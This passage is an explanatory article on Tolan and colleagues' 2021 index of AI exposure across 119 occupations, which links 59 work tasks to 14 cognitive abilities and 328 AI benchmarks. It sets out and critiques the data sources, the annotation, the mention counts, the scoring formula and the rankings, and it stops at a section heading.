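# Tolan et al.'s index of occupational exposure to AI: tasks, cognitive abilities and benchmarks

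## What the index measures and the data on work behind it

An occupational exposure index ranks jobs by how closely their work relates to a particular technology. Economists and computer scientists have built several for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018 to gauge which parts of the labour market it will affect. In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) ranked 119 occupations using an index with three layers: 59 work tasks, 14 broad cognitive abilities that those tasks require, and 328 benchmarks, the standard datasets, contests and tests on which researchers compare AI systems. An occupation scores high if its tasks rely on abilities that much current AI research also addresses.

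Five of the six authors worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and the sixth, José Hernández-Orallo, worked at the Universitat Politècnica de València. They came from two fields whose researchers rarely write together. Enrique Fernández-Macías had earlier classified work tasks at Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, while Hernández-Orallo and Fernando Martínez-Plumed study how to evaluate AI systems.

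The project grew out of a difficulty with the word "task", which labour economists and AI researchers use differently. Fernández-Macías, Gómez and colleagues, an overlapping team, compared the two uses in a 2018 position paper, *A multidisciplinary task-based perspective for evaluating the impact of AI autonomy*. For a labour economist, a task is a unit of work activity that produces output, and it can be as broad as supervising staff. In an AI contest, a task is much narrower. MediaEval, a series of contests in multimedia retrieval, defines a task by a dataset, a statement of the expected inputs and outputs, a set of correct answers and a metric. The position paper set out a plan to find a description of work that would fit both humans and machines, but it contained no index.

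A working model followed in February 2020, when Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues (2020) presented *Does AI Qualify for the Job?* at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The model already had the 59 tasks, 14 abilities and 328 benchmarks. It could be used to identify which jobs AI research might affect, or which research would have to grow before AI could affect a given job. The same year, the Joint Research Centre issued a longer working paper that focused on occupations, *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2020). The final version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 2021. Its main technical change from the conference paper is in how it weights each kind of work. In the conference paper, a kind of work could count for more just because the surveys asked more questions about it, so the journal version first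 averages similar tasks together.

### Exposure as technical potential

Tolan and colleagues claim only to measure AI's technical potential to do things at work. A high score does not indicate whether an employer will install the software, or whether the software will replace the worker or help her. They give economic reasons for this limit. A machine that can do a task may still cost more than the person who does it now, and a firm may have to reorganise before the machine is useful. If the machine makes the product cheaper, demand may rise and employment with it. They cite the economist James Bessen, who argues that new technologies have transformed occupations much more often than they have replaced them. They expect the same of AI in the short and medium term, but do not test that expectation. They also leave out automation that needs no AI, such as the self-checkout machines that replace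 supermarket cashiers.

"Technical potential" somewhat overstates what goes into the score. The AI side of the index counts documents that mention each benchmark, so it measures how much attention researchers pay to a problem, not how well machines solve it. Tolan et al. acknowledge that breakthroughs do not always come where the effort is greatest and that a busy field may turn out to be a dead end, but they assume that a high share of attention goes with progress that will reach real applications soon. Exposure is more safely read as how closely an occupation's work is connected to what AI research is working on. Inferring what AI can do from exposure requires one assumption, and inferring what firms will adopt requires another, which Tolan et al. make explicitly when they discuss wages and inequality.

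### Why abilities stand between tasks and benchmarks

Hardly any work tasks have a counterpart among AI benchmarks, which makes it hard to build such an index by matching the two directly. Progress in machine translation plainly concerns translators, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that it is much harder to say how far research on language processing affects a lawyer. The list of work tasks includes "lifting or moving people" and "calculate prices, costs or budgets", while the list of benchmarks includes ImageNet (a collection of labelled photographs), Atari video games and RoboCup robot football.

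Tolan et al. link work tasks to AI benchmarks through the cognitive abilities that both require. No job in the data requires anyone to play the board game Go, but a program that plays Go well needs memory and planning, as do many jobs. Reading e-mails, writing them and advising customers all require the ability to understand language, so an index based on abilities can classify all three as exposed before any company has built a product for them.

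In 2018, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored tasks by their suitability for machine learning. One property on their checklist was whether large digital datasets of inputs and outputs exist for the task or could be created. Tolan and colleagues' main objection is that a task only acquires such a property once somebody is considering it for AI, so the checklist will tend to find exposure where developers have already been looking. A second use of the ability layer is to break a single score down into the abilities that produce it.

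The index assumes that research on planning in one setting is informative about planning in another. However, Tolan et al. note that most benchmarks have narrow goals, which a specialised system may meet most efficiently. A program can plan very well in Go, for example, and still be unable to plan a delivery round. The assumption seems safer for language models, because one system handles many kinds of text, than for the game-playing programs tested on some of the best-known benchmarks.

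The index uses abilities rather than skills. Tolan et al. treat an ability as innate and primary, while a person acquires a skill by combining abilities with experience and knowledge of a domain. The 2018 position paper by Fernández-Macías and colleagues illustrates the difference with legal work. Searching a database of case law is a task. Arguing and counter-arguing over evidence, some of it possibly false, is a skill, and the capacity to learn a new legal procedure is the more general kind of capability that the index tries to capture. Tolan et al. prefer abilities on the grounds that knowledge and experience "are not suitable properties of AI", so linking benchmarks to skills would introduce more measurement error. That premise fits an image classifier of 2018 better than a language model that has absorbed a great deal of written knowledge. The other argument for using abilities, that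 one ability serves many tasks, does not depend on it.

### Three sources on what people do at work

The method first describes each occupation by 59 task intensities. A task intensity is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the task matters in that occupation or how much time it takes. No single international source covers all 59 tasks, so the team combined three.

The European Working Conditions Survey, which Eurofound has run since 1990, asks workers about the conditions and organisation of their jobs. One question is "Does your main paid job involve lifting or moving people?", with seven answers from "All of the time" to "Never". The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) tests adults in literacy, numeracy and problem solving, and also asks how they use such skills at work. A typical question is "Do you read letters, memos or e-mails?", with five answers from "Every day" to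 "Never".

O*NET, the US database of occupations, draws on surveys of workers, job postings and expert research. Occupational analysts curate the result, so it provides one value per occupation rather than individual answers. For example, it uses a seven-point scale to rate the level of "oral comprehension" that a job requires.

To make the three comparable, Tolan and colleagues rescaled every variable to run from 0, the lowest possible intensity, to 1, the highest. If the steps are evenly spaced, the five answers to the e-mail question become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The team then averaged the answers of all workers in each occupation. If three clerks scored 1, 1 and 0.25 on reading e-mails, for example, their occupation would score 0.75. The team used the occupations in ISCO-3, the three-digit level of the International Standard Classification of Occupations, which has groups such as "medical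 doctors", "shop salespersons" and "heavy truck and bus drivers".

The rescaled scores share a range but measure different things. The question about lifting people measures a share of working time. The question about e-mails measures frequency, so a daily reader scores 1 whether the reading takes five minutes or five hours. The O*NET rating measures how demanding the requirement is. A 0.6 from one source is therefore not the same quantity as a 0.6 from another, and comparisons of one task across occupations are more reliable than comparisons of two tasks within an occupation. The 59 scores also do not add up to a working day. Fernández-Macías, Hurley and Bisello (2016), in *What do Europeans do at work?*, the Eurofound report that introduced the original task database, stress that a single activity can involve several kinds of task at once. A teacher in front of a class, for example, is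 also processing information and solving problems.

### From 59 tasks to 14 task indices

The 59 tasks fit into a classification that Fernández-Macías developed with Martina Bisello, also of Eurofound. *Measuring the Content and Methods of Work* (Fernández-Macías and Bisello, 2017) separates what people do at work from how they do it. The "what" depends on whether the work transforms material things, information or relations with other people. The "how" covers methods, such as autonomy, teamwork and routine, and tools, such as machines and computers.

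The AI index uses only the "what", so it leaves out routine, the central variable in two decades of research on computers and jobs. One argument for leaving it out comes from Fernández-Macías and Bisello, who argue that the amount of routine in a job reflects how managers have organised the work more than what the work is. Their example is manufacturing, which Taylor and Ford made routine to reduce the control of craft workers. But the omission means that two jobs with the same content get the same score even if one is far more standardised, and so perhaps easier to automate.

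On the content side the classification branches into 14 task indices, the groups within which the method later averages the tasks.

| Object of the work | Number of tasks | Task indices | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things (physical) | 10 | strength; dexterity | carrying or moving heavy loads; finger dexterity |
| Information (intellectual) | 31 | uncodified information; business, technical and humanities literacy; accounting and analytic numeracy; information gathering and evaluation; creativity and resolution | read bills or invoices; use advanced maths or statistics; solve unforeseen problems |
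| People (social) | 18 | serving; teaching; selling and influencing; managing | work directly with the public; instruct or train people; plan the activities of others |

The groups differ widely in how many tasks they contain. Serving appears to have only one, working directly with the public, while selling and influencing has about eight, several of them near-duplicates from different sources (such as "persuasion" and "persuading or influencing people"). Without the averaging, persuasion would be counted several times.

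Some of the "tasks" in the list are not tasks in the economist's sense. Deductive reasoning, number facility and written expression are included because the Eurofound team took part of its material from O*NET's modules on abilities and skills. For these entries, the next step of the method links one ability to another, so the layers are no longer clearly separate. The list also includes an index for uncodified information, meaning sights and sounds that nobody has yet turned into text or numbers. Tolan and colleagues show it in their classification table but state in a footnote that the data for it did not yet exist, so it is unclear what the fourteenth index was based on.

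### How far the data can be trusted

If two sources both measure physical work, their data should broadly match on which jobs are physical. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the items in a set become more strongly correlated. In its standardised form it equals *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of them. Tolan and colleagues report values between 0.8 and 0.9 for variables that measure similar concepts. In their 2016 report, Fernández-Macías and colleagues give values of 0.80 for physical tasks, 0.91 for intellectual tasks and 0.82 for social tasks.

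Researchers commonly regard such values as good, but a long list of items can reach them with only modest agreement. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81. Alpha also cannot detect an error that all the items share. Bisello, Fana and colleagues (2021) report a more informative check on the next version of the database in *A comprehensive European database of tasks indices for socio-economic research*. They correlated the sources with each other, index by index. Most of the correlations for intellectual tasks were above 0.70, but those for technical literacy and creativity were only 0.53 and 0.59. In a factor analysis, which groups indices by statistical similarity, the intellectual indices tended to group by source more than by concept. Yet the alpha for intellectual tasks was 0.96. The data therefore probably capture the broad contrasts between occupations, but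 they deserve less confidence on fine differences in intellectual work.

Some of the error comes from survey respondents. Dissatisfied workers may exaggerate how routine their jobs are, as the Eurofound report notes, and new recruits may not know the answer. Averaging reduces random errors but also removes real differences. Judges and commercial lawyers, for example, do different work but share a single row in the data, "Legal professionals". The O*NET task data can't show such differences at all, because the source has only one value per occupation.

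O*NET also describes American jobs, but the index applies its values to Europe. Tolan and colleagues argue that an occupation's content varies little between countries, and that most of the variation is in work organisation and the use of technology, which they leave out of the index. This defence is reasonable for broadly similar rich economies but weaker elsewhere. Bisello and colleagues later replaced O*NET with an Italian survey built on the same model, so their data were European but still used one country to represent many.

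The gaps in the list of tasks may matter more. Fernández-Macías and Bisello revised their classification in *A Taxonomy of Tasks for Assessing the Impact of New Technologies* (2020), but Tolan and colleagues did not yet have data on four of the additions: navigation, the visual and auditory processing of uncodified information, information search, and planning. They expect the effect on their results to be marginal. They argue that AI researchers pay little attention to navigation, so giving it more weight would barely change the scores. The same argument does not work for vision or search, because their figures place visual processing and "attention and search" among the abilities that AI researchers work on most. Jobs that consist largely of processing visual information or searching for information could well be more exposed than the index shows.

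Bisello and colleagues say the work on the AI index helped expose these gaps. Their database fills all four and adds an index for caring. The Joint Research Centre's own revision, *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), uses 108 tasks and 127 occupations.

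## Linking tasks and benchmarks to 14 abilities

To link the 59 tasks to the 328 benchmarks, the team used a list of 14 cognitive abilities that José Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Karina Vold published in 2019. Tolan and colleagues sorted the abilities by whether a person or machine applies them to people, ideas or things.

| Group | Ability | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| People | Emotion and self-control | reading other people's emotions and managing one's own |
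| People | Mind modelling and social interaction | working out what others believe, want and intend |
| People | Metacognition and confidence assessment | judging one's own limits and when to delegate |
| People | Communication | getting a message across through a suitable channel |
| Ideas | Comprehension and expression | understanding and composing texts, stories and ideas |
| Ideas | Planning and sequential decision-making | comparing courses of action by their consequences |
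| Ideas | Memory processes | storing new information for later use |
| Ideas | Attention and search | picking out what matters among things that do not |
| Ideas | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | generalising from examples and building on earlier knowledge |
| Ideas | Quantitative and logical reasoning | drawing new conclusions from numbers, facts or rules |
| Things | Sensorimotor interaction | sensing and handling objects |
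| Things | Navigation | moving oneself or objects along a safe route |
| Things | Visual processing | recognising what is in images or video |
| Things | Auditory processing | recognising speech, music, alarms and other sounds |

In their 2020 working paper, Tolan and colleagues ran a cluster analysis that grouped metacognition with the social abilities, even though metacognition concerns one's own limits. The other two groups also matched the ones used here.

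Hernández-Orallo writes in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that the list's makers started from two classifications in psychometrics (the measurement of human mental abilities), the contents of a handbook on animal cognition, and several lists of the main areas of AI. They merged synonyms and related terms until they had a manageable number. A list based only on human abilities would not have been suitable, because psychologists group abilities by how they correlate across people. Two quite different capacities can end up under one heading because people who have one tend to have the other, and that correlation need not hold in machines.

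The main test for keeping two abilities separate was whether a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. Transcription software, for example, can turn speech into text without understanding it, so auditory processing and comprehension are separate abilities. The test alone does not settle on 14 abilities, because a system could also conceivably add well and multiply badly, so how finely to divide cognition was a judgement. The list excludes narrow skills such as driving, as well as general intelligence and creativity, which would influence everything else on it. It also excludes personality traits, on the grounds that a designer can imitate them by changing a machine's goals.

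### Marking the tasks by hand

Seven researchers from sociology, cognitive psychology, computer science and economics linked the tasks to the abilities, and six of them marked each task. They used a grid with a row for each of the 59 tasks and a column for each of the 14 abilities. An annotator put a 1 in a cell only if the ability was "absolutely necessary" for the task.

A rubric had one question for each ability. All the questions began with the same words and tested whether all instances of a task inherently require a robot or a human to use that ability. Notes narrowed the questions. Memory counts only if the task involves storing something new for later, since almost any task uses short-term memory. Learning has to take place during the task, so applying a concept learnt years ago does not count. Ordering a deck of cards is too simple to count as reasoning.

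The annotators followed the Delphi method, which pools expert judgement by having experts answer separately, look at the group's results, and answer again. They completed two rounds, with a discussion in between. Average consensus rose from about 81% to 88%. The annotators also became stricter, with the average number of abilities per task falling from 6.03 to 5.34.

The team's consensus measure for a cell works out as |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the share of annotators who marked the cell, so it is not the percentage who agreed. It equals 1 when all six agree, 2/3 when one dissents, 1/3 when they split four to two, and 0 when they split evenly. An average of 88% therefore means that, on average, about 5.6 of the six annotators were on the majority side of a cell.

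That is high agreement, but many of the cells were easy, such as whether standing involves arithmetic. Consensus was 74% on "resolving conflicts and negotiating", one of seven tasks with marks printed in the paper. The rise in agreement between rounds is weak evidence that the links are correct, because the annotators had seen each other's answers. Tolan and colleagues note that the second-round marks were not independent.

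The journal article and the appendix to the 2020 working paper give the same averages, 6.03 and 5.34, but describe the count differently. The article counts an ability as assigned to a task once two annotators have marked it. The appendix counts it after a single mark and refers to 62 tasks. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong. If the averages come from the single-mark count, the index itself has fewer than 5.34 abilities per task on average.

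### Two marks out of six

For the index, the team converted the marks into yes-or-no links, counting two or more marks as a yes. They chose this threshold so that a single outlying annotator could not create a link. But it also lets two annotators overrule four, which fits poorly with a rubric under which an ability must be absolutely necessary.

For carrying heavy loads, all six annotators marked sensorimotor interaction and navigation, and exactly two marked attention and search, but all three abilities count equally as links. The rule produces 21 links across the seven published tasks. A threshold of four marks would leave 16, and conflict resolution would lose its links to planning and logical reasoning. The conference paper by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had kept the share of annotators who chose each link, which preserves the difference between two marks and six. Tolan and colleagues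 instead test how much the ranking changes when they raise or lower the marks.

The "all instances" wording matters at least as much as the threshold. Reading a manual is not linked to visual processing because, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out, a blind person can read it in Braille. Teaching is not linked to emotion and self-control because only one annotator thought every instance of teaching required it. Writing letters is linked only to comprehension and communication, presumably because a routine memo needs no planning or insight into the reader, even if a difficult letter does. "Standing" is not linked to any ability, so it cannot connect an occupation to any AI research.

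These answers follow from the rubric, which counts an ability only if the task could not be done without it. Most jobs, however, depend on how people normally do the work, and nearly everyone who reads manuals at work reads them by eye. Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that annotators often assigned sensorimotor interaction where they might have assigned vision or hearing. The same criterion has the opposite effect on the AI side, because a benchmark made of photographs cannot be done without vision. The index therefore shows a great deal of AI research on vision and very little work that needs it, and part of that mismatch comes from the rubric's wording.

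A yes-or-no link also ignores difficulty. "Calculate prices, costs or budgets" and "use more advanced maths or statistics" have the same link to quantitative reasoning. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a successor to the rubric, which Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed also worked on. It adapts seven of the 14 abilities to language models and replaces the yes or no with levels of demand from 0 to "5+", each with worked examples. A puzzle about what one person falsely believes might be level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applies the scales, which made it feasible to rate 16,108 test questions.

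The new rubric also includes five areas of knowledge. Tolan and colleagues had avoided skills because they did not regard knowledge as a suitable property of AI. Zhou and colleagues found that language models differ in knowledge, and that model size accounts for most of the difference.

### Linking the benchmarks

A group of AI researchers linked the 328 benchmarks to the same abilities, using the same criterion of necessity. Tolan and colleagues do not report the group's size, a second round or any measure of agreement. The benchmarks came from the team's earlier surveys of AI papers and from public collections, chiefly Papers With Code, a website that tracked published results. The benchmarks cover fields from image recognition and translation to robotics and automated deduction.

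The working paper reports how many benchmarks each ability received, splitting a benchmark equally when it needs several abilities. Attention and search received the equivalent of 72.6 benchmarks, comprehension 71.2, vision 67.0, conceptualisation 42.5 and quantitative reasoning 33.3. These five account for 87% of the benchmarks. Planning and memory received about five each, navigation and sensorimotor interaction about two each, and metacognition none.

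A single link between a benchmark and an ability describes their relationship only coarsely. Zhou and colleagues rated individual questions from common language-model benchmarks and found that many benchmarks also required abilities their designers had not meant to test. Many also did not cover the full range of difficulty for the ability they were meant to measure.

### Why the index counts mentions

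The team chose benchmarks with enough published results to track progress, but decided against using those results. Their main reason is that scores on different tests have no common unit. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example that adding a video-game score to a translation score would be meaningless. Even on a single benchmark, such as the object-recognition image set COCO, researchers report results with several metrics, and progress looks different depending on the metric. Scores also jump at some thresholds and barely move at others, and the team criticises an earlier index by Felten and colleagues for using performance trends for this reason. Finally, two specialised systems that each excel at one test may be impossible to combine into one that does both.

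Tolan and colleagues therefore measure research intensity, or how much attention a benchmark receives. They searched for each benchmark in AITopics, an archive run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that automatically collects news, blog posts, conference papers and journal articles about AI. For each year, they counted the documents that mention each benchmark and rescaled the counts to add up to 100% across the list. If ImageNet had 300 of 10,000 mentions in a year, its intensity for that year would be 3%. They then averaged the yearly shares over a chosen period. Rescaling keeps growth in the archive from looking like growing attention to every benchmark, but it also means that one benchmark's share can rise only if others fall.

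Martínez-Plumed and colleagues convert benchmark intensities into ability intensities by calculating **a** = **Rb**. Here **b** lists the intensities of the 328 benchmarks, and **a** gives one research intensity for each ability. **R** is the grid of links between benchmarks and abilities, scaled so that each benchmark's links add up to 1. For example, a benchmark with an intensity of 0.03 that needs three abilities adds 0.01 to each. The journal article and the 2022 extended abstract print a formula that leaves out **b**, but their charts of research intensity by ability do use the benchmark intensities.

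As a check, Tolan and colleagues repeated the exercise with Google Trends, which measures how often people search for a term. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.43. More than 80% of the benchmarks had search interest at or near zero, and excluding the zeros raised the correlation to 0.68. The team takes this as support for the method, but the higher figure leaves out most of the obscure benchmarks. The check also cannot reveal an error that affects both sources, such as inflated counts for a benchmark whose name is also an everyday word.

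### Benchmarks with ordinary names

Tolan and colleagues publish the average intensity of each of the 328 benchmarks for roughly 2008–2018, but some of the values are hard to believe as measures of research.

| Name in the list | What it is | Average intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Go | board game | 0.173 |
| UCI | repository of machine-learning datasets | 0.094 |
| MNIST | images of handwritten digits | 0.063 |
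| DRIVE | eye scans for tracing blood vessels | 0.050 |
| MR | film reviews to classify as positive or negative | 0.042 |
| ImageNet | labelled photographs | 0.029 |
| GLUE | set of language-understanding tests | 0.003 |
| SQuAD | questions about Wikipedia passages | 0.0008 |

DRIVE, a specialised set of eye scans, scores 1.7 times as high for attention as ImageNet, the benchmark most closely associated with the rise of deep learning. This is probably because "drive" is a common word, especially in articles about self-driving cars. STARE, another set of eye scans, scores 0.0004. "Go" is an even more common word than "drive", "MR" can stand for magnetic resonance or mixed reality, and UCI is also the name of a university. The list also includes RACE, OCCLUSION, Mushroom, spider and Florence, which are all ordinary words or names.

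The paper describes no filter for such false matches. If the team used one, the trend for Go suggests that it did not work well. The fitted trend for Go's share of mentions declines slightly over the decade, even though the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016 and the press covered the match widely. Shogi, a comparable board game with a less ambiguous name, has an intensity nearly 600 times lower than Go's.

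The index may also understate research on planning, navigation and robotics. DARPAGC, DARPAUC, RLCOMP and PLANNINGCOMP all score exactly zero. The first two are probably the DARPA Grand Challenge and Urban Challenge, well-known races for driverless cars, and the others look like competitions in reinforcement learning and planning. Hardly any journalist or researcher would write those abbreviations. If the team searched for these exact terms, it would have missed most mentions of the competitions.

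Such errors matter because the weights are concentrated. The five highest entries (Go, UCI, MNIST, Wikipedia and DRIVE) hold 43% of the total weight. Tolan and colleagues say that playing Go well takes memory, learning and planning. If Go's weight of 0.173 were divided equally among those three abilities, each would gain about 0.058. Memory and planning each have only about 1.6% of the benchmarks, so most of their apparent research intensity could come from mentions of the word "go". The top five abilities are the same whether one counts benchmarks or weights them by mentions, so ambiguous names do not explain their lead.

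### Where research went, 2008–2018

Visual processing, attention and search, comprehension, conceptualisation, and quantitative reasoning attracted the most research over the decade. Navigation and sensorimotor interaction attracted little, and mind modelling and metacognition almost none. The share of research devoted to visual processing and to attention and search grew, while the shares for planning, comprehension, emotion and quantitative reasoning slipped. Tolan and colleagues note that work on every ability still grew in absolute terms because AI research was expanding so fast.

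Tolan et al. assume that heavy research soon leads to applications, and they cite machine translation and object recognition as examples. They also argue that researchers lose interest in problems that are already solved or still too hard. MNIST is a counterexample, since programs could read its digits almost perfectly long before 2008. Its share of mentions still rose through the decade because researchers kept using it as a convenient first test.

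Language poses a more serious problem for the assumption. The share of research on comprehension was falling just before large language models made it one of the most widely applied abilities in AI. Part of the problem is that long averages understate activity on new benchmarks. SQuAD appeared only in 2016, so most of the years in its average are zeros. The final ranking uses intensities from 2018, which reduces this lag, but a count of mentions still cannot distinguish a field that is about to succeed from one that is only attracting a lot of research.

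The low values for social abilities need similar caution. Tolan and colleagues suggest that they are low because researchers lacked suitable benchmarks and the problems were hard. The lack of benchmarks is enough to explain the value for metacognition, because no benchmark in the list is linked to it and its research intensity would be zero however much researchers worked on it. By 2025 Zhou and colleagues could measure both metacognition and mind modelling in language models, and they found that models trained to reason step by step were better at mind modelling. The Joint Research Centre's 2026 revision, *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era*, keeps the 14 abilities and the weighting by research intensity, and extends the list to 352 benchmarks.

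## Calculating the score and reading the rankings

The exposure score combines what a job requires with what AI researchers work on. Tolan and colleagues calculate it in four steps from three inputs: the occupation's 59 task intensities, the yes-or-no links between tasks and abilities, and the research intensity of each ability.

1. They multiply each task's intensity by its links. If task *i* needs ability *j*, the result is the task intensity *t*ᵢ. If not, it is 0.
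2. Within each of the 14 task indices, they average these values for each ability.
3. They add up the averages for each ability across the indices, which gives a total *s*ⱼ. Dividing by the sum of all the totals gives the ability's weight in that occupation, *w*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ / Σ*s*. The 14 weights add up to 1.
4. They multiply each weight by the ability's research intensity *a*ⱼ and add up the products, so the score is Σ*w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ.

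They then convert the scores into percentile ranks among the 119 occupations.

The journal article's printed equation for *a* omits the counts of mentions, but the research intensities in step 4 must include them. The rankings use intensities for 2018, and only the counts differ from year to year, since the links between benchmarks and abilities have no date.

### A worked example

This example compares two jobs, a clerk and a labourer, using only three tasks. Each task is the only one in its task index, so the averaging in step 2 changes nothing. The links between tasks and abilities come from the published grid, but the intensities are all invented. Writing letters needs comprehension and communication, calculating prices needs quantitative reasoning, and carrying heavy loads needs sensorimotor interaction, navigation, and attention and search. The clerk's intensities are 0.9 for letters,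 0.6 for prices and 0.1 for loads, and the labourer's are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9.

| Ability | Research intensity | Clerk: total | Clerk: weight | Labourer: total | Labourer: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.9 | 0.273 |
| Comprehension | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.061 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.222 | 0.2 | 0.061 |
| Communication | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.061 |
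| Sensorimotor interaction | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.9 | 0.273 |
| Navigation | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.9 | 0.273 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 2.7 | 1 | 3.3 | 1 |

The clerk scores 0.48 / 2.7 = 0.178 and the labourer 0.515 / 3.3 = 0.156. Without the division in step 3, the labourer would score higher, at 0.515 to the clerk's 0.48, because carrying loads has three links and each one adds to the total.

The division does not fully correct for the number of abilities linked to each task. Carrying accounts for 69% of the labourer's task intensity (0.9 of 1.3) but 82% of the weight (2.7 of 3.3). In the published grid, resolving conflicts is linked to seven abilities and calculating prices to one, so resolving conflicts can count for much more at the same intensity. In their conference paper, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues avoided this by splitting each task's intensity among its abilities. Under that rule,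 the clerk would score 0.183 and the labourer 0.162.

The gap between the two jobs in this example also depends heavily on one disputed link. Without the two-vote link from carrying loads to attention and search, the labourer's score falls to 0.245 / 2.4 = 0.102, while the clerk's falls only to 0.45 / 2.6 = 0.173, which more than triples the gap.

### Does needing more abilities lower a job's exposure?

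Tolan and colleagues justify the division by comparing a surgeon with a person who classifies offensive content online. Vision may matter equally in both jobs, but the surgeon also has to handle instruments. They argue that progress in machine vision would therefore affect the surgeon less, and that the division accounts for the extra effort of coordinating several abilities.

Because the weights add up to 1, the score is a weighted average of research intensities. An additional ability therefore lowers the score only if its research intensity is below the job's current score, and raises it if it is above. In the worked example, linking carrying loads to attention and search made the task more demanding but raised the labourer's score from 0.102 to 0.156.

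The surgeon scores lower than the content classifier only because sensorimotor interaction attracts little research. Suppose vision has a research intensity of 0.30 and sensorimotor interaction 0.10, and the surgeon needs both equally. The classifier then scores 0.30, the surgeon 0.20, and a porter who needs only sensorimotor interaction 0.10.

In the 2020 working paper, Tolan and colleagues give a different reason for the surgeon's lower exposure. They argue that good machine vision would have little impact on surgery unless machines were also good at sensorimotor interaction. If so, the surgeon should score no higher than the porter, since lacking that ability would hold a machine back in both jobs. Scoring each task by the lowest research intensity among the abilities it needs would produce that result. An average instead lets heavy research on one ability make up for light research on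 another.

The formula also doesn't account for whether a worker needs the abilities at the same time. A surgeon who has to see and cut at once would score the same as someone who checks images in the morning and moves boxes in the afternoon, if the totals matched.

An average is easier to defend if a job counts as exposed when software can help with part of it. A surgeon can use a program that reads scans even if no robot can perform the surgery. Tolan and colleagues define exposure in close to this way, so the formula fits their definition better than it fits their argument about surgeons.

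The division also removes absolute amounts, so halving every task intensity in a job would leave its score unchanged. Tolan and colleagues warn about this when they compare ability profiles. Emotion and self-control has a larger weight for shop salespersons than for teachers, which means that it is a larger part of what selling requires, not that selling takes more self-control than teaching.

### The 2021 ranking

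Engineers and computing professionals have the highest exposure scores, and cleaners, kitchen assistants and street vendors have the lowest. The table lists the top five occupations, the bottom five and seven in between. The last two columns show each occupation's percentile after Tolan and colleagues lowered or raised the annotators' marks.

| Occupation | Published percentile | With fewer marks | With more marks |
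|---|---|---|---|
| Electrotechnology engineers | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.941 |
| Database and network professionals | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.874 |
| Software developers and analysts | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.882 |
| Other engineering professionals | 0.975 | 0.924 | 0.992 |
| Mathematicians, actuaries and statisticians | 0.966 | 0.824 | 0.983 |
| General office clerks | 0.798 | 0.857 | 0.664 |
| Locomotive drivers and related workers | 0.723 | 0.966 | 0.252 |
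| Medical doctors | 0.714 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Primary and early childhood teachers | 0.706 | 0.697 | 0.731 |
| Retail and wholesale managers | 0.370 | 0.193 | 0.857 |
| Nursing and midwifery professionals | 0.244 | 0.176 | 0.454 |
| Heavy truck and bus drivers | 0.227 | 0.303 | 0.303 |
| Waiters and bartenders | 0.042 | 0.059 | 0.244 |
| Domestic, hotel and office cleaners | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.084 |
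| Food preparation assistants | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| Vehicle, window and laundry cleaners | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Street vendors (excluding food) | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.328 |

The office clerks' 0.798 means that they rank 95th of 119 occupations, counting up from the least exposed. Each occupation counts once, however many people work in it. The score does not mean that AI could do 80% of the clerks' tasks, or that 80% of their tasks are exposed.

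Percentiles also make small differences look large. The working paper gives the scores before conversion to percentiles, on a scale where the highest is 1. The lowest score, for street vendors, is 0.77, and about half of all occupations score between 0.87 and 0.93. Doctors score 0.928, nurses 0.874 and heavy truck drivers 0.861. In that version of the ranking, nurses are 15 places above truck drivers, although their scores differ by only 0.013. The scores are close together because most occupations need a similar mix of abilities, so their averages vary little.

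Some of the rankings are hard to explain. Farmers who raise both crops and animals have a percentile of 0.866, well above lawyers at 0.731. Hotel and restaurant managers have 0.118, while managers in business administration have 0.756.

### How far the ranks move

To test the ranking, Tolan and colleagues shifted the annotators' marks for each ability up and down by that ability's standard deviation, then recalculated the percentiles. The percentile for doctors hardly changed. Locomotive drivers were among the most exposed occupations with fewer marks (0.966) but in the bottom third with more (0.252). Retail managers rose from 0.193 with fewer marks to 0.857 with more.

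Tolan and colleagues expect the uncertainty in the marks to have a "limited effect" on the ranking, but their results support this only for some occupations. They use stars to rate how stable each occupation's percentile is. Of the 119 occupations, 49 get the top rating, with percentiles that range over at most 0.129. Another 23 get no star because their percentiles range over more than 0.369, which is more than a third of the scale.

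Most of the unstable occupations are groups of managers or of machine operators and assemblers. Nine of the ten manager groups have no star, and all nine rise in the ranking when the marks increase. Six of the nine operator and assembler groups have no star, and all six fall. This is probably because extra marks link social tasks to heavily researched abilities. For resolving conflicts, for example, attention and search got only one annotator's mark, as did conceptualisation. One mark was too few for a link, but a modest upward shift would create both links. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to managers' exposure.

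The top and bottom of the ranking are steadier. The top five occupations stay above 0.82 in all three versions, while refuse workers, kitchen assistants and office cleaners stay below 0.1. The test covers only the links between tasks and abilities, and it moves all the marks in the same direction. It does not cover errors in the research intensities, such as the inflated counts for benchmarks whose names are everyday words.

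### Why work with ideas ranks high

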